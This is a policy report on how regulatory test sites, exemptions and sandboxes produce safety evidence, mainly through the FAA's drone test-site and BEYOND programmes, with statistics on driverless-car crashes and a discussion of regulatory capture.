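# Designated test sites and testing exemptions as sources of safety evidence for regulating high-risk AI

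## How test programs are meant to turn trials into safety evidence

Governments usually want proof that a hazardous product is safe before they allow it into general use. For a new kind of product, that proof may not exist yet, so many governments run test programs that let companies try the product in set places or under set conditions when the ordinary rules would forbid or delay it. In return, the companies are meant to supply information from the trials, and officials are meant to use it when they write permanent rules. The United States has such programs for drones, driverless cars and medical devices, and a growing number of countries have them for artificial intelligence.

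The programs address a circular problem. A regulator who wants to write a rule for delivery drones that fly out of the pilot's sight needs to know how often such drones come close to other aircraft. Nobody can find out without flying them, and nobody may fly them routinely until there is a rule. If regulators guess, they can be too lenient or too strict. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, describes both risks for driverless cars. Officials might accept cars that are more dangerous than human drivers, or hold back safer cars and so prolong the deaths that human drivers cause. A limited trial provides some of the missing information with less risk than routine use.

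### Sites, permits, exemptions and sandboxes

Permission to test comes in several legal forms. A test site is a place or institution that a government designates for trials, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has done for drones. A testing permit lets a company test on public ground; California issues them for driverless cars. A testing exemption allows trials of an unapproved product, subject to conditions, wherever they take place. The main example here is the investigational device exemption (IDE), which lets American researchers study an unapproved medical device in people.

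A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which firms test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Utah's AI office, for instance, can waive state rules or cap fines for up to two years while a company runs a pilot, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. Sandboxes commonly admit four to twenty organizations at a time, for three months to two years. That may be enough for officials to learn how a product works, but it is rarely enough to count uncommon harms.

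### From trial to rule

Whatever a test program's legal form, information from its trials has to pass through the same evidence pipeline. Someone runs a trial, someone records what happened, the record reaches the regulator, someone analyzes it, and the regulator makes a rule or a decision. Information can be lost at every step, and the FAA's drone programs provide several examples.

A trial may not test the conditions that regulators need evidence about. The FAA's BEYOND program logged more than 40,000 drone flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS). Fewer than 763 took place without a visual observer, a person on the ground who watches the sky around the drone, according to a federal audit described in Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. Flights with an observer provide little evidence of how a drone performs without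 one. DRONELIFE (2025) reports that two of the program's lead participants, public bodies working with drone companies, accounted for 95 percent of the BVLOS flights, so the data may not reflect the variety of operations a general rule must cover.

Even a good trial yields little safety evidence if its records are poor. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) audited the pilot program that preceded BEYOND and found that problems with planning and data requirements had hindered the program. In any field, records often list accidents but omit the amount of activity, so no one can calculate an accident rate.

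Whether the regulator gets the test record depends on the data-sharing arrangement, which sets what testers must report, to whom, in what form, and who may publish it. Loose terms let a company submit a summary when the regulator needs the log. Other terms give officials ample information but let no one else see it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, some supervisors share their final report on a sandbox only with the legislature or other agencies. Outside researchers then cannot check it.

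Even complete records can contain too little data to analyze. Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes. According to Kalra and Paddock, researchers at Virginia Tech compared this record with human driving and found signs of fewer minor crashes. They could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths because the cars had not driven far enough.

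Finally, someone has to use the results. According to Unmanned Airspace, the auditors of BEYOND concluded that the FAA collected and shared data but was "not using comprehensive data to inform rulemaking". Kalra and Paddock recommend "planned adaptive regulation", in which the regulator decides in advance how the results will be used. It plans from the outset to run pilot studies, schedules safety reviews, and changes the requirements based on their findings.

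### Four tests of usable evidence

Data can pass through every step of a test program and still be of little use as safety evidence. Useful evidence requires a measure of exposure, outcomes that all firms define the same way, a basis for comparison, and a regulator able to check the data and act on them.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, such as miles, flights or patients. Google's 11 crashes are informative only when divided by the 1.3 million miles driven, which gives a rate of about 8.5 crashes per million miles.

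That rate is more than four times the 1.9 reported crashes per million miles for American drivers in 2013. But seven of Google's 11 crashes were too minor to require a report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and without them the rate falls to about 3.1. Many crashes by human drivers also go unreported, and Kalra and Paddock also give an estimate for all human crashes, about 3.8 per million miles. Google's cars therefore did much worse than people or slightly better, depending on what counts as a crash, though with so few crashes neither result is firm. Comparisons between two companies that define a crash differently could be misleading in the same way.

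Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead because the human benchmark changes over time. American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). The benchmark is also an average that includes motorcycles, country roads and snow, which don't apply to a taxi fleet in a warm city. It is better to compare the fleet with people driving in the same places.

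TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that includes both exposure (miles driven) and a comparison with human drivers. Waymo is the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project. Over roughly 50 million miles, its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

A regulator needs staff and legal powers to check test data and act on it. An agency with no engineers to audit a log, or no authority to suspend a test, gains little from excellent data.

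### What a clean record can prove

The harms that worry regulators most are rare, and a trial often ends without a single one. This leaves some room for risk, and the room is easy to calculate. Suppose that every trial carries the same chance *p* of a serious harm, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *N* trials without harm is then (1 − *p*)^*N*. The largest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

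(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

Under the rule of three, if *N* trials produce no harms, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/*N*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can claim a death rate of at most about 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, since 3/*N* is an upper bound rather than an estimate of the risk.

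The arithmetic also assumes that someone was looking for harm. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, advises asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long.

Kalra and Paddock apply the same reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. If *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a failure and *C* is the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*). For the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95 percent confidence, *n* is 275 million miles. The rule of three gives almost the same result (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

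And that is the easy version, in which nobody dies. The table gives their results for harms of different frequency.

| What the test would show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if the test has no such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
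| Rate 20% lower than the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes so many miles because it requires about 96 deaths. Smaller differences between the car and a human driver take even more miles to detect. To show a 5 percent improvement in the death rate, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety from fatal crashes by test-driving before release. That remains right, although driving hundreds of millions of miles has since become possible. Waymo's published totals for its cities add up to about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

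The 275 million miles are enough only for a record without a death. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million. The method also treats all miles as alike, but a company changes its software and moves into new cities over time, so early miles may be weak evidence about the later car. The evidence is stronger for more common harms. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three instead of an expected 58. A difference that large can be detected without billions of miles. However, Waymo reached this mileage by operating a large service, so the figures could not have informed the first decision to allow its cars on the road.

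### Arguing beyond the count

Before release, a developer needs more than a count of harms to argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a driverless taxi, the developer might combine evidence from road miles, simulations, staged tests of rare situations and an analysis of hardware faults, and explain why together it supports operation in one city up to a certain speed.

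The strength of a safety case depends on its assumptions. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) treat any test environment as a stand-in for the real one. Test results support a claim about the deployed system only if the test resembled real conditions in the respects that matter, covered the relevant situations, and used instruments that would have detected a failure. They judge the evidence by the weakest of these three, so an excellent simulator cannot make up for poor monitoring. Even when all three are strong, they hold that the evidence supports the claim but does not prove it. They also warn that regulatory sandboxes may make a process legitimate without producing any technical evidence. Because the developer usually writes the safety case, it needs a reader with the skill and authority to reject it.

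### Capture and jurisdiction shopping

Companies in a test program produce the evidence for rules that will later bind them, which raises the suspicion of regulatory capture. Scholars were writing about capture by the 1950s, but *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971, is its best-known statement. In it, the economist Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He gave the example of Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. The two states limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

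Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gains from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners always succeeds. They define capture as an industry deliberately steering regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They say anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest was in a form others can dispute, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter has since suggested in ProMarket that the statutes the legislature passed can be a starting point for defining the public interest.

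This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases, since companies seldom document such intentions. They think false alarms are more common. Suppose an agency drops a reporting requirement after test companies lobby against it. The lobbying is evidence of intent and action, but a critic would still have to show that the public needed the reports, and that the agency dropped the requirement because of the lobbying and not because it lacked the staff to read them. If the critic succeeded, this would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken the rules that bind them. The older theory dealt mostly with firms that wanted rules to keep competitors out. This could also happen in a test program if the companies already in it help write entry requirements that only they can meet.

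Capture also varies in degree. When it is weak, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. The sensible response in that case is to repair the program.

Jurisdiction shopping is choosing where to test, or who reviews the test, because the oversight is lighter. Carpenter and Moss mention a related practice in finance, where banks choose their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. A company's presence in a lenient state is poor evidence of jurisdiction shopping by itself, because firms also choose places where the weather suits their sensors, engineers or patients are easy to find, costs are low, or they expect customers. Better evidence would be an internal document or public statement that gives lighter oversight as the reason, a move soon after one jurisdiction tightened its rules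 or refused a permit, or a trial that one reviewer rejected and another then approved unchanged. It would also be evidence if firms with worse safety records moved more often than their competitors in the same business. A company that runs the same tests in strict and lenient places at once, and reports the same data from both, would be less suspect.

Companies gain a limited amount by shopping around for waivers, because a waiver protects a company only where the authority that granted it has power. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a company with a Utah waiver that is still liable under California and federal law.

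## The FAA's drone test sites, 2012 to 2026

In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress told the FAA to set up six drone test sites under a five-year program. The FAA chose six public bodies by competition in 2013 and had sites running the next year in Alaska, Nevada, New York, North Dakota, Texas and Virginia. Congress ordered a seventh in 2016, which went to New Mexico State University. Congress repeatedly extended the program, and in 2024 it allowed the FAA to add two more sites. The FAA picked the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma and the Indiana Economic Development Corporation in January 2026, bringing the total to nine. That is the legal maximum, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *§44803 Unmanned aircraft system test ranges*.

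The FAA's *UAS Test Site Program* page states that the program's main objective is to verify that drones and their operations are safe before they join ordinary air traffic. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, the agency's term for a drone.) The U.S. Department of Transportation likewise said in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Duffy & FAA Administrator Bedford Announce Two New Designated Sites* (2026) that the two newest sites would help the FAA "gather critical safety data".

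*Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the fullest account of what the first seven sites supplied and what the FAA did with it. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress.

### How a site works

A public body, usually a university or a state agency, runs each site. It signs an agreement with the FAA that sets out safety procedures and the data it must report. The agreement falls outside most federal contracting rules, so the two sides can tailor its terms.

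The FAA then grants the site certificates of waiver or authorization, which permit flights that the ordinary rules forbid, such as flights out of the pilot's sight. Each certificate covers a specific activity and period, and sometimes a single model of drone. The seven sites held 56 certificates in February 2019. A certificate can apply far from the site. The Alaska site, for example, held certificates for test ranges in Hawaii, Tennessee and Oregon, and one of the Oregon certificates allowed flights up to 15,000 feet. Since 2015 the sites have also had a "blanket" certificate for flying small drones in uncontrolled airspace almost anywhere in the country.

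Companies pay the sites for drone testing. To fly under a site's certificate, a company leases its drone to the site, which operates it. A company can instead apply to the FAA for its own permission, but a site may already hold a suitable certificate, and its staff know what the FAA expects. Site staff told GAO that they had worked with more than 440 public and private users.

### The Mission Logging System

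The FAA built a database called the Mission Logging System for the sites' flight records. An entry includes the flight's length, the aircraft type, whether the drone left the pilot's sight, and any accident or incident. The sites also send the FAA quarterly and annual reports.

The system held records of 14,917 flights from April 2015 to December 2018. There were 2,126 in the last nine months of 2015, 6,008 in 2016, 3,995 in 2017 and 2,788 in 2018. The Virginia test site flew the most, 4,379, while the New Mexico site, which joined late, flew only 267.

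FAA officials attributed the decline after 2016 partly to a change in the rules. Part 107, which took effect in August 2016, let certified pilots fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without asking the FAA first, as long as they flew by day, below 400 feet, within sight and not over people. Much simple testing no longer needed a certificate, and the FAA required the sites to log only the flights that did. It asked them to log the others too, but site staff told GAO that they had conducted more flights than the system contained. The yearly totals therefore don't reliably show how much testing took place. Some site staff and users also said that later projects were more complex and involved more work besides flying.

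The log has strengths as safety evidence for the flights it covers. It includes flight times, so an analyst can calculate failure rates. The sites also report incidents from a common list, including engine failures, fires in flight and any departure from the terms of a certificate. These details come from *UAS Test Data Collection and Analysis* (2020), a study by ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA. The study team included four of the test sites.

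The log's main weakness is that it provides what ASSURE called "limited information regarding test objectives, test approach, and test results". An entry can show that a drone flew out of its pilot's sight for 20 minutes without an accident, but it may not show that the flight was meant to test a collision-avoidance sensor, or whether the sensor detected the other aircraft.

Comparisons are difficult too. Pilots flying under Part 107 must report accidents, but not lesser incidents or hours flown, so there is no equivalent rate for ordinary drone flying. Other organizations with FAA certificates report flight data, but to a different system.

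The number of flights is also small for studying rare harms. Even if none of the 14,917 flights had ended in a particular kind of accident, its rate could still be as high as one in 5,000 flights by the rule of three. This estimate assumes that all the flights carried the same risk, which they did not.

### What GAO found

GAO worked on its audit from July 2018 to January 2020. It analyzed the flight log and interviewed staff from all seven sites, FAA and NASA officials, industry groups and 18 current or former users, including at least two from each site. The users were not a random sample, so their answers may not be typical.

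The auditors found that the FAA had used test-site data directly in only "a few cases", and gave two examples. In one, the FAA drew on research at a test site to develop a noise standard for drones, but the data did not come from the flight log. The other was still a plan when the auditors heard about it in February 2019. Officials intended to use the log and other site data to decide on a company's application to deliver packages.

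The FAA had intended to do much more. In a 2016 document, it said that by September 2016 it would analyze the flight data for trends, display them on dashboards and share them. Officials told GAO that the log could in theory help them measure risk. For instance, they could combine records of lost control links with the time of day and drone model to see what made a lost link more likely. But they had not made this work a priority and had concentrated on what the 2012 law explicitly required, which was to open the sites, set standards for flying there and eventually report to Congress.

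### Why so little of the data was used

This had several causes, the first of which was funding. The FAA has never paid for the sites' general operations. They depend on user fees, state funds, research grants and commercial investment, and some staff told GAO that NASA contracts had been their largest source of income. Customers pay for the tests they need, but according to ASSURE, a customer "generally does not wish to bear the cost" of an extra measurement for the FAA that does not help its own application. The law also restricts who can pay for the flights that produce the data. The sites have done most of their testing as operators of public aircraft, a status that lets them fly for purposes such as aeronautical research but not for compensation.

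The FAA also believed that it could not demand more data. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars federal agencies from spending money that Congress has not appropriated and, with few exceptions, from accepting free services. FAA officials took this to mean that, unless the agency paid, it could not direct the sites' research or obtain research data beyond the operational and safety data required under the certificates. When GAO recommended that the FAA consider whether to collect more, the agency objected that it could not make sites hand over data from their private customers. GAO kept the recommendation but limited it to data "within the agency's authority to request", and suggested that the FAA could use its agreements with the sites to request such data.

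The size of this legal obstacle is therefore uncertain. The FAA was already getting flight records and incident reports without paying for them, because it required them as a condition of permission to fly. It might also have been able to require a short statement of what each flight was testing and whether the test succeeded. Requiring a customer's full results would have been harder to justify, because they cost money to produce and have commercial value.

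Some test site users did not want the public to know that they were customers. The FAA compiled an annual fact book linking the sites' research to its own plans for drones, but kept it internal because it might contain proprietary information. Officials also worried that publicity would make them look like promoters of particular sites. The final report to Congress, first due in 2017 and later postponed to 2023, was not meant for the public either. GAO thought the FAA could explain what it was learning without disclosing proprietary information.

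The FAA owned almost 15,000 records, at no charge, but did little with them and had no plan for analyzing them. Lack of money and legal doubts limited what the log contained, but they don't explain this inaction, since the agency could still have calculated failure rates from the records it had.

### Where evidence from the sites changed decisions

Evidence from the sites did sometimes lead to decisions. The clearest case involved an insurance company, presumably State Farm, the only insurer on GAO's list of interviewees. The company wanted to inspect damaged homes with small drones that would fly over people and out of the pilot's sight. Its work with the Virginia site on a safety case took more than a year and included dozens of experiments on risks such as a sudden loss of power, which could drop the drone onto a roof or a bystander. In November 2018 the FAA allowed the company to fly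 its fleet this way for insurance inspections in sparsely populated communities nationwide.

ASSURE describes the Virginia site's general method, which helps explain the success. The applicant first describes the proposed flights in detail. The team lists the hazards, proposes a way to reduce each one, and identifies which measures lack supporting data. It then designs tests and decides, before running them, what result will count as success. If a measure fails its test, the team changes the operation or finds another measure. Finally, the team assembles the results into a safety case and submits it to the FAA.

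Under this method, every test addresses a question the FAA must consider, unlike most entries in the flight log. The applicant also has a reason to pay for the data, and the FAA has a reason to read them because it must decide on the application. The drawback is that the evidence supports one company's permission and may not be shared with others. ASSURE's *UAS Safety Case Development, Process Improvement, and Data Collection* (2023) says that whoever ran the tests should decide whether to share the results, and notes that some will refuse because the tests were expensive. A second insurer might then have to repeat them.

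The other success benefited many more operators. The FAA gave the test sites unusually flexible blanket certificates and watched how they used them. Officials told GAO that the sites had maintained an acceptable level of safety, and that this made the agency confident enough to give other certificate holders more flexibility, such as permission to fly over larger areas. This is close to what a test site is for, which is to try relaxing a restriction for a few operators before relaxing it for others.

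The evidence behind that second decision is harder to judge than the insurer's. The officials described what they had observed, but the audit does not include an accident rate or the threshold they used. Test sites also employ professional pilots, so their record may make the same permission look safer than it would be with less experienced pilots.

The FAA also used research that it funded. Six of the test sites took part in a project that evaluated drone detection equipment at four American airports, and the results informed minimum performance standards for such equipment.

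### After the audit

The FAA issued a plan for analyzing test-site data in September 2020. It covered the analysts' methods and questions, including whether the data supported allowing more complex flights. The FAA also improved its public website. The status page for GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) lists the recommendations for both changes as closed and implemented, which for the plan means GAO had confirmed that it existed. GAO wrote that the FAA "should now be better poised" to use the data, which is a prediction, and cited no rule or standard that had come out of the analysis.

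In November 2018, the FAA asked ASSURE to work on a related project, which was to find out which test data could help the agency approve safety cases. The researchers built a database to record the purpose of each test, the risk it addressed and the result, all of which the flight log lacked. They entered data from more than ten projects and prepared a trial application for flights out of the pilot's sight. The FAA was supposed to review the application and decide on it, which would have shown whether the system helped a regulator. ASSURE reported in 2023 that the FAA did not complete the review "due to resource constraints". The researchers, who had built the system themselves, could therefore evaluate it only from the applicant's side.

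Congress returned to the subject in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. It instructed the FAA to tell the sites what data to collect, how to remove identifying details so that the data could "flow more readily" to the agency, and what kinds of testing would help most. It also ordered an outside study of the FAA's research partnerships, which appeared as the National Academy of Public Administration's *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025). (AAM stands for advanced air mobility, which includes air taxis.)

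The study found that many of the old problems remained. The paying customer still owned the test data, often under a nondisclosure agreement, and private users had to share only flight data with the FAA. Sites wanted the agency to be clearer about what it needed. The FAA shared information inconsistently across all its drone partnerships. Its agreements specified what partners should send to the agency but did little to make them share with one another. Project managers changed often and did not always know about relevant research elsewhere in the FAA. Companies that submitted data often heard late or not at all whether the data were relevant or sufficient.

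The National Academy of Public Administration concluded that the FAA uses its partners' research in making rules. It named ASSURE and BEYOND, the later program for flights out of the pilot's sight, but not the test sites. It recommended that partnership agreements require or encourage data sharing and explain how the FAA will use the data. It also recommended that the FAA ask Congress for basic funding for the sites, whose unsteady income made them reluctant to hire staff or invest in equipment.

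There is some evidence that public money makes results more available. Since 2019 the FAA has run a program that matches what companies spend on certain tests at the sites. By the National Academy of Public Administration's count, only 3 of 12 projects in the first two rounds produced a public report, but all 17 in the next two did. The program did not require companies to publish, so funding alone cannot explain the improvement. However, the FAA owns the results of projects it funds and can release them.

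Congress has set aside $6 million a year for such matching from 2025 to 2028, to be split evenly among the sites, according to the FAA's *UAS Broad Agency Announcement Program* page. With nine sites, that is about $667,000 each. The money brings the sites customers, but it is not the steady operating budget that the study recommended.

The FAA has also begun sharing data with a test site. AVweb's *FAA Radar Data Program Launches at UAS Test Site* reports that the North Dakota site became the first non-federal participant to receive the agency's unfiltered radar feed. The state has built the feed into a system that supports drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. This makes the site more useful to operators but gives the FAA no information about the results of their tests.

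The FAA published its proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight in August 2025, so data from the test sites added in 2026 came too late to shape that draft. The data could still inform later rules.

### Do user fees amount to capture?

The sites earn much of their income from the companies whose drones they test, which creates a conflict of interest. The same staff may run a customer's tests and help that customer prepare an application to the FAA. The sites also compete for customers, so a site that reported too many failures might lose business to another.

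A conflict of interest alone is not regulatory capture. The FAA, not the test sites, makes the rules and approves the applications. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, a critic would have to show that FAA policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Neither GAO nor the National Academy of Public Administration reports such a case, but neither was looking for one, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence against capture.

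Of the 18 test-site users that GAO interviewed, 13 said public information about the sites' research was limited and 11 wanted the FAA to provide more, which suggests that users were not trying to keep the program obscure. The FAA was also willing to refuse requests. The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2018 that one of the FAA divisions reviewing requests for waivers of the small-drone rule had turned down most of those it received, usually because the applicant had not supplied enough information.

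Four test sites helped design ASSURE's database. The ASSURE team proposed collecting more than the FAA's log did, although the test sites' involvement and the project's aim of minimizing the burden on users could have led it to ask for less. The team also said that incident reports from ordinary drone operators would be very helpful.

The fees also gave customers most of the say over what the sites studied. Customers' interests overlapped with the public's, since companies tested many technologies that the FAA considered important, such as collision avoidance and secure control links. But no company has much reason to pay for a study that would help all its competitors, such as a comparison of failure rates across makes of drone. Basic federal funding would make such work easier to commission. The sites support this idea, though they have a financial interest in it.

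### Did companies take their research abroad?

Several site representatives told GAO that companies might postpone their research or do it in another country, because the FAA would not say when it would routinely allow more complex flights. They also complained about slow approvals. One site had waited three years for a waiver to fly drones out of the pilot's sight, and its staff could not understand why. FAA officials called that case an outlier and said such waivers usually took 90 days or less. The inspector general's 2018 report partly supports both sides. One of the divisions reviewing requests was meeting its target of handling 80 percent within 90 days, but the FAA was slow with complex requests, which test-site customers often needed to make.

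The National Academy of Public Administration heard similar complaints five years later. It reported that testing abroad can be cheaper and quicker, and that some countries make it easier to fly drones over people beyond the pilot's sight. Companies can also test in the United States without an FAA certificate by using NASA's or the Defense Department's own secured airspace.

This evidence makes it plausible that some companies left, but it does not show how many. Neither report names a company that moved or counts the flights that went elsewhere. The main witnesses run test sites, so they lose income when a customer leaves and would gain from faster approvals. A foreign regulator that decides faster might still require the same evidence, in which case a company that went there would be avoiding delay rather than oversight. Moving to a country with easier conditions for flying over people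 is closer to jurisdiction shopping, but even then it would matter whether that country had misjudged the risk or had less air traffic.

FAA officials told GAO that tests abroad would be less useful to the companies because American airspace is busier and more complex. If that is right, such tests would also be less useful to the FAA, even if the companies shared the results. Companies testing abroad also make no entries in the Mission Logging System, so the FAA cannot tell from its own records how much research it has lost.

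## Drone flights beyond the pilot's sight: the pilot programs and the proposed rule

The FAA also looked for evidence outside the test sites, from drones doing ordinary work such as delivering medical supplies and inspecting aircraft. In 2017, in response to a presidential memorandum, it began the three-year UAS Integration Pilot Program. The agency selected state, local and tribal governments, which partnered with private drone operators. The flights were meant to speed up the safe use of drones and help the FAA write rules for more complex operations.

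The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the program had made progress but fell short of what companies and participants had expected. The program had trouble with planning and data requirements, FAA offices had difficulty coordinating with one another, and staff turnover frustrated participants. When the program ended in October 2020, the FAA started a successor, BEYOND, to work on the remaining problems, including BVLOS flight. The auditors said that the FAA had applied some lessons from the pilot program to BEYOND, but that some of the same difficulties persisted. They could not tell when BVLOS flights would become economically viable nationwide.

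A company that has to post visual observers along a route to watch the sky loses much of what it saves by using a drone. BEYOND therefore had three increasingly difficult goals: flying beyond the pilot's sight without an observer, doing so repeatedly, and doing so at scale.

### What BEYOND participants had to report

BEYOND is a set of partnerships with no fixed location. Its eight lead participants include the Choctaw Nation, the city of Reno, an airport authority in Memphis and three state transportation departments. Each signs an agreement with the FAA and makes its own arrangements with companies. Participation is voluntary, and the FAA provides no money. Some organizations, including the Choctaw Nation and the body that runs the Virginia test site, belong to both BEYOND and the test site program.

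The FAA required more information from BEYOND participants than from a test site's private customers, who share only flight data. Participants had to submit monthly flight reports, anomaly reports, and a twice-yearly narrative of their successes and problems, according to the National Academy of Public Administration.

The standard form from 2021, the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Monthly Operational Flight Reports*, was in some ways well designed. It had fields for the number of flights, the hours flown, the population density below and the number of flights with an anomaly. It defined an anomaly for everyone as an event less serious than an accident or incident, such as a lost control link, that forced the operator to use a safety measure or took the drone outside its permitted limits. An analyst could calculate comparable rates from these entries.

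Operators had to list flights individually if the drone used detect-and-avoid technology, which helps it stay clear of other aircraft. Where feasible, they also had to describe each encounter with an aircraft within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 2,000 feet vertically, including how close the two came and whether the drone maneuvered. These records are valuable because close encounters are much more common than collisions.

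But the form had no field for whether the drone left its pilot's sight or whether a visual observer was present. Its field for the number of the FAA waiver or other permission was a poor substitute, because an operator with permission to fly without an observer may still use one.

In November 2024 the FAA proposed to simplify the reporting in a filing with the White House budget office, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) BEYOND and Partnership for Safety Plan (PSP) Programs* (2024). The FAA would remove 19 of the 22 existing forms and reports, change the other three and add three new ones. The items to be removed included BEYOND's test data submissions, maintenance reports and semiannual narratives. The FAA lowered its estimate of annual responses from 176,089 to 375.

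The actual loss of data was probably less drastic than it looks. The FAA based the new estimate on what it had received in the previous two years, so the old estimate had evidently been far too high. Nine of the 19 items belonged to a separate program for private operators. The National Academy of Public Administration still listed the semiannual narratives among BEYOND's requirements in April 2025, so the FAA may have continued to collect them.

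### The inspector general's 2025 audit

The inspector general's office published an audit of the FAA's BVLOS work on June 30, 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, BEYOND had logged 70,563 flights by the end of its first phase in 2024, 48,383 of them BVLOS. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports the auditors' slightly lower count of just over 44,000 BVLOS flights, of which fewer than 763, or under 2 percent, had no observer.

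The FAA's other partnerships with drone operators logged 85,753 flights, 94 percent of them beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), but every one had an observer. Together, the programs produced roughly 125,000 BVLOS flights. Fewer than 763 of these were flown without an observer, the kind of flight a rule for routine operations most needs evidence about.

The FAA set a modest target, asking each lead participant to complete eight BVLOS flights without an observer in one month and more in later months. Three of the eight participants partly met this target, and only one achieved such flights at scale. Overall, the participants met just one of BEYOND's six operational performance measures. All of them blamed technical obstacles and the lack of drone traffic management systems, which would let several operators share the same airspace. Half also said the measures did not suit their proposed operations.

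The auditors also found errors in the data. The FAA had put several operators under the wrong partnership program. For one operator, the FAA's flight count did not match the lead participant's. The FAA recorded another operator's BVLOS flights as having an observer, but the operator told the auditors that no observer had been used. If the operator was right, the figure of 763 may be too low. Staff entered some of the data by hand, which made mistakes more likely.

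Even accurate records would have been hard to use, because the FAA did not combine data from all its offices. Behm (2026), who was then leading the inspector general's office, repeated to Congress the auditors' criticism that the FAA was writing rules without comprehensive data (*Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*). The FAA's rulemaking team had also decided that it no longer needed data on economic and social benefits, although collecting them was one of the program's goals. The auditors worried that the FAA would not know whether communities accepted the flights.

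The auditors' complaint about rulemaking is compatible with the National Academy of Public Administration's view that BEYOND's data informed FAA rules, because rule writers can use some of a program's results without having all of the agency's flight data.

### What 763 flights could show

Even if all 763 flights without an observer ended safely, the accident rate could still be as high as 3/763, or about 1 in 254 flights, by the rule of three. At that rate, a million flights would produce almost 4,000 accidents. This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of the danger.

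The same calculation for all 48,383 BVLOS flights gives an upper bound of about 1 in 16,000. That bound is much tighter, but it mostly describes flights with a person watching for other aircraft. The trials needed to establish that the detect-and-avoid equipment worked at least as well as that person, because otherwise the bound would not apply to flights without an observer.

Even if it had met the FAA's target, the program would have been too small to measure the rate of rare accidents directly. If all eight participants had made eight flights a month without an observer for four years, they would have completed 3,072 flights. With no accidents, the upper bound on the accident rate would have been about 1 in 1,000 flights. The program could still have shown that such flights were practical, and its encounter records could have shown how well the equipment kept drones away from other aircraft.

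### The FAA's record on approvals

The FAA approved 1,229 BVLOS operations in 2020 and 26,870 in 2023, and the number is forecast to exceed one million by 2027. The auditors said the waiver process had "significantly improved" during BEYOND. The FAA also cut the average time to certify a drone delivery company as an air carrier from two and a half years to between six and eight months. In July 2024 it allowed several companies to fly commercial drones BVLOS in the same airspace in North Texas, the first such flights in the United States.

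These figures show that the FAA became faster and more willing to approve flights, but they do not measure how safe the flights were. The count of approvals is also a poor measure of how many companies gained experience. By October 2024 the FAA had issued 190 BVLOS waivers to 134 operators, so most of the approvals must have taken other forms.

As at the test sites, evidence was most useful when an applicant collected it for a particular decision. The Choctaw Nation, for example, based a safety case on shielding, or flying close to obstacles such as buildings or trees, where crewed aircraft seldom go. According to the FAA, the resulting waiver replaced one that had permitted flights beyond the pilot's sight with a visual observer.

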